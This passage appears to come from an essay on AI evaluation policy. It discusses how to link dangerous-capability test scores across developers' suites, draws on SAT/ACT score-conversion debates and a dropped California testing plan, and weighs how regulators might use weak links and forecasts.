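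*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. Two of these assumptions are that the testers drew out the model's abilities adequately, and that a model that fails the test tasks could not do the dangerous ones either. The paper still supports running tests whose assumptions nobody can justify, but would not let developers use the results to argue that a model is safe. For a link, the list of assumptions would also need to include the linking group, the date and the correlation between the suites.

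The opposing view is that people will draw conclusions from any common number that it doesn't justify, however it is labeled. Testing specialists argued about this when tables for converting between SAT and ACT scores were first proposed. According to Moses, supporters hoped to spare students from taking too many tests, while Angoff in 1962 and Lindquist in 1964 objected, partly because people might misuse the tables. The National Research Council likewise warns that when scores from a less reliable test are reported on the scale of a more reliable one, some users may ignore the larger margin of error.

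Rewards make misuse more likely. California once considered letting each school district choose from a list of commercial tests, which the state would link in order to rate its schools. Many experts doubted that satisfactory links were possible. Others feared that districts would pick the test closest to their own curriculum, since schools could earn money for high scores. The state dropped the plan and chose a single test. AI developers write their own test suites, so they have more freedom than those districts would have had.

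The objection is strongest against a conversion table, because a reader can copy "62 on A's suite equals 35 on B's" without the surrounding warnings, and the sentence itself shows no doubt. "A 37 per cent chance of reaching B's threshold" is harder to quote without its uncertainty, though somebody could still present it as "probably safe". When the link between the two tests is weak, an auditor should therefore leave out the table and publish the probability, the range and the group of models they are based on.

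Officials could also use a weak link only to choose which models to test directly, and never to declare a model safe. But developers would have little reason to share data if doing so could only lead to more testing. Officials could offer something in return, such as a later place in the testing queue for models with very low forecasts.

Statistics cannot settle how much uncertainty to accept, and the National Research Council's *Uncommon Measures* (1999) left that decision to policymakers and educators. Two officials could read the same forecast correctly and still act differently. One who accepts at most a 5 per cent chance of missing a dangerous model would have A's model tested on B's suite, while one who accepts a 40 per cent chance would not.
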